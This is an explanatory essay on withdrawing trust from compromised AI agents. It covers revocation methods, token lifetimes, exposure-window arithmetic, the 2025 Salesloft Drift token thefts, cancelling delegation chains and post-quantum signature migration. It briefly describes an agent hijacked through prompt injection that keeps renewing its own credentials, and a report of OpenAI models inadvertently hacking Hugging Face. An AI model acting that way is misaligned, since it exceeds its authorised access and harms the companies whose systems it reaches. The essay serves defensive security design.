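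With an online status check, the relying party sends the issuer one serial number and gets back a signed answer. The answer is fresher, but the issuer learns which sites each person visits, or which agents each company hires. The issuer also has to answer promptly. In November 2020, a slowdown in Apple's status service kept many Mac owners from opening their apps. Most browsers avoided such failures by accepting a certificate when no answer came, which made the check useless against an attacker who could block the answer. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, shut down its status service in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons. The service had been handling about 340 billion requests a month.

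The hotel's agent could fix the privacy problem by fetching its own signed status and presenting it with its certificate, as websites can already do. The travel company would then have to decide how old a status it accepts, and what to do if the agent presents none. King and colleagues suggest rejecting credentials of unknown status when the stakes are high, and accepting them with a later check when the stakes are low. If the hotel agent's status is unknown, the travel company could therefore ask for room prices and check the status later, but it should not pay.

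With short-lived credentials, no one has to announce a compromise, because a stolen credential soon expires. Let's Encrypt now offers six-day certificates. The maximum lifetime for public web certificates fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. King and colleagues recommend lifetimes of hours or days for an agent's credentials and minutes to hours for access tokens, with renewal after 50 to 75% of the lifetime. However, agents then depend on the issuer's renewal service. If agents renew one-hour tokens after 40 minutes, an outage of just over 20 minutes will start to shut them out. A million such agents would also send the issuer about 417 renewal requests a second.

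The remaining method is for one service to notify others as soon as something goes wrong. The OpenID Foundation completed a standard for this, the Shared Signals Framework, in September 2025. A service registers in advance with the company that handles its logins. If that company ends a session or learns of a stolen password, it sends a signed message, and the service can cut off access. Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours because it can cancel them early through a similar system, though its notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

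If nobody detects the theft, however, the thief has the full 28 hours. Pushed signals also suit established partners better than strangers, because the sender has to know in advance which services to notify. The list of those services reveals where an agent does business, and recipients learn from each message that somebody has had a security problem.

### How much can a thief do in an hour?

The exposure window is the time during which others still accept an agent they should no longer trust. If D is the time it takes to detect the compromise, S the time the news takes to spread and L the credential's remaining life, the window is

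W = min(D + S, L)

The table shows the largest number of actions a thief could take at ten a minute, starting with a newly issued credential.

| Credential's life | Nobody notices | Noticed after a day, with another hour for the news to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 | 600 |
| 6 days | 86,400 | 15,000 |
| 90 days | 1,296,000 | 15,000 |

Faster revocation makes no difference to the one-hour token, because it expires long before anyone detects the theft. For the 90-day credential, faster detection helps far more than faster revocation. Cutting the revocation delay S from an hour to a minute would prevent 590 actions, while detecting the theft in an hour instead of a day would prevent 13,800.

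Some practical details lengthen the time that a compromised token remains usable. King and colleagues advise relying parties to allow for clocks that disagree by about five minutes, which adds 8% to the life of a one-hour token but doubles that of a five-minute one. They also suggest that relying parties refresh stored revocation data every few minutes for sensitive work and hourly for the rest. An hourly refresh does little for a one-hour token, which may expire before the relying party learns that it was revoked.

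The limit L also no longer applies if the attacker can renew the credential. Many OAuth systems issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens for months. An attacker who steals both can keep access for much longer than an hour. An agent hijacked through prompt injection renews its own credentials as usual, so the attacker keeps access until somebody notices.

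The number of actions is only a rough measure of harm. One request can export a whole customer database, while 600 requests for room prices may do no harm. A limit on an agent's spending or data exports therefore reduces the damage even when nobody detects the theft.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 an attacker stole data from hundreds of companies by using OAuth tokens held by one supplier, Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Its AI chatbot, Drift, talked to visitors on customers' websites and used the tokens to record potential buyers in the customers' Salesforce databases.

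The attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025, according to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. From there the attacker got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. Google's threat researchers, who track the attacker as UNC6395, gave the main dates:

1. From 8 August the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases, then searched it for passwords and access keys to other services.
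2. On 9 August the attacker also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts that were connected to Drift.
3. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.
4. On 26 August Google published its findings. Two days later it reported the email thefts and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The victims included Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that each customer had approved. An allowlist of applications would have let them through, and multi-factor login didn't help, because a token is accepted as proof of an earlier login.

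The Salesforce tokens were exposed for at least 12 days, from the first known misuse to revocation. Revocation didn't end the danger, because the stolen data contained other credentials, such as passwords and keys that customers had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. It learned of the theft only on 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens. A notice of revocation should therefore also state when the compromise began and what the thief could have read.

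Okta, an identity company, was also a Drift customer, but the attacker tried to use its token and failed because Okta had restricted its Salesforce connection to approved internet addresses. This simple check blocked the attacker before anybody knew about the theft.

The attacker in the Drift case was an outsider, but an agent's own operator may also be slow to react. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Only OpenAI could stop the models themselves, though Hugging Face could protect its own systems.

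### Cancelling the middle of a chain

Suppose the travel company discovers at 19:05 that an attacker controls its agent. The agent has already given the hotel's agent permission to charge €420 until 19:15. Whether that permission remains valid depends on how the delegation chain was built.

If the payment service checks the status of every link, cancelling the travel company's link stops the charge immediately. If the employer's server issued the hotel's agent a separate token, that token stays valid until 19:15 unless the server recorded which token it came from. With a macaroon, the payment service can refuse the original token, but this also cancels the permission of every other agent whose token derives from it. All these designs can limit the delay by ensuring that no permission outlasts the one it came from.

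Cancelling one link can affect many agents. If every agent hires three others, an agent with three levels below it has 39 agents working under its authority (3 + 9 + 27). Most of them will be honest, and they should lose only the permission that came through the compromised agent. The hotel's agent can no longer charge for this booking, but it should keep its own certificate and its other customers.

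Work already under way has to be handled separately. At 19:05 the hotel may be holding a room that nobody has paid for, or the payment may have gone through without a confirmation. The hold will lapse by itself, but a completed payment needs a refund. In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it, such as a cancellation for a booking. Agents could use the same method, but the compromised agent can't clean up because it has just lost its authority. The employer could give the assistant a separate permission in advance that covers only cancellations and refunds.

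Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The assistant also has to recheck what the travel company's agent sent before anyone detected the compromise. If the attacker took over at 17:00, a hotel recommendation from 18:00 is suspect even though the agent's credentials were valid at the time.

Within one company, an administrator can switch off every agent involved. Reid and colleagues stress that no organisation can do this once agents cross company boundaries. The employer can tell the travel company and the payment service to stop, but it may not know which other agents they hired, so each company has to pass the news on. In a chain of four companies, if each checks the previous one for updates every hour, the last could hear of the revocation four hours late. If all four checked with the original issuer, the delay would be at most an hour, but they would all need to know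 who the issuer was.

Software for agents doesn't yet handle the withdrawal of trust well. In Liu and Yu's prototype, each verifier keeps its own list of keys and can revoke a key locally, but there is no lasting way to distribute the revocation to other verifiers.

### False alarms and false reports

A system that cuts agents off quickly will also cut off some honest ones, since most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If a marketplace passed every alarm on to its partners, the honest agents it had flagged could lose business everywhere at once.

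King and colleagues distinguish revocation, which is permanent, from suspension, which an administrator can lift after an investigation. Suspension is a better response to a suspicion, but the agent still loses its current work. Under their draft, a suspended credential keeps its original expiry date, so an agent with a one-hour token would probably need a new one by the time an investigator had cleared it. A milder response is to let the agent finish low-value tasks but require a person to approve its payments.

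A competitor could also file a false report against an honest agent. In 2017 the journalist Hanno Böck tested how carefully certificate issuers check reports of stolen keys. He published a fake private key for a domain he owned and reported it to Symantec as stolen. Symantec revoked his certificate, although the key didn't match it. Symantec could easily have checked the report properly, because anyone who has a private key can prove it by signing a new message. No such proof exists for prompt injection. An accuser can show that an agent behaved badly, but the agent's owner may reply that the accuser planted the instruction or invented the record.

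Even a justified revocation can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. In July 2024 the certificate issuer DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore in one of its procedures for checking who controls a domain. Industry rules required it to revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours. Some customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, couldn't replace theirs in time, and one obtained a court order to delay the revocation. DigiCert extended the deadline for customers in exceptional circumstances. A network of agents would need similar exceptions, but attackers could also request them.

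### When the signature scheme itself may be weak

Revocation works only if attackers can't forge signatures. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. Repairing a program's code will not remove such weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods, and they did not name the algorithms or say whether agents' signatures are affected.

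Both companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the new US standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

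A broken signature scheme would be worse than a stolen key. An attacker who can forge an issuer's signature can create a new certificate each time somebody cancels an old one, and could forge the revocation list as well. Relying parties would have to reject the whole scheme. To replace it without shutting out honest agents, companies would need to work in roughly this order:

1. Find every place that uses the old scheme, including certificates, delegation tokens, software updates, logs and attestation hardware.
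2. Update relying parties' software so that it can verify new signatures as well as old ones.
3. Create new issuer keys, distribute them to relying parties and give each agent a new key and certificate.
4. Stop accepting old signatures.

An attacker can use an old signature until the last step is complete, but a travel company that takes that step early will lose contact with every hotel that has not upgraded.

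The size of post-quantum signatures and keys is another obstacle. *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, 2026) recommends ML-DSA-44, a US standard, for new signatures. Its signatures take up 2,420 bytes and its public keys 1,312, compared with 64 bytes each for the most popular scheme today, according to Cloudflare. Opening a secure web connection can involve five signatures and two public keys (InfoQ, 2025), which would take up about 14.7 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44 instead of 448 bytes.

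Delegation chains would grow in the same way. Agents usually send tokens as text in the header of a web request, where one ML-DSA-44 signature takes up about 3,200 characters. Many web servers reject headers longer than about 8,000 characters by default, so three signed permissions in one header would exceed the limit. DNS, the internet's address system, has a similar problem. Cloudflare's DNS service began checking ML-DSA-44 signatures in September. In *Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver*, Ivezic (2026) warns that signatures of this size don't fit the way DNS normally sends data, and also warns of downgrade attacks, which trick a system into accepting weaker protection.

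A proposal called Merkle Tree Certificates may let web certificates avoid most of the extra size. An issuer records many certificates in a log and signs a summary of it. Each certificate then needs only a short proof that it is in the log, and browsers download the signed summaries separately. Software that doesn't receive the summaries can use a longer version with the full signatures. Many agents connect without a browser, so their developers would have to add support for the compact version.

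Cloudflare (2026) has moved the deadline for its post-quantum upgrade from 2029 to 2027. It aims to be ready to issue post-quantum certificates by the end of March, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), but Chrome won't trust them until it approves Cloudflare. Already, 73% of human connections to Cloudflare use post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys. Those connections still rely on older certificates to prove a site's identity, which matters most for trust between agents. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migrations in the first half of 2027.

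Companies may have to change signature schemes more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but it shows that a newer scheme isn't necessarily safe. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) treats the ability to swap algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Liu and Yu's design allows this because it works with any signature scheme that has the same security properties. Attestation hardware may be less flexible, since a chip that can sign with only one scheme has to be replaced when the scheme changes.

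Someone who can forge an old signature can also backdate a false delegation record. A company that may need its records in a dispute should therefore have an independent service timestamp them with a new scheme while the old signatures are still credible.
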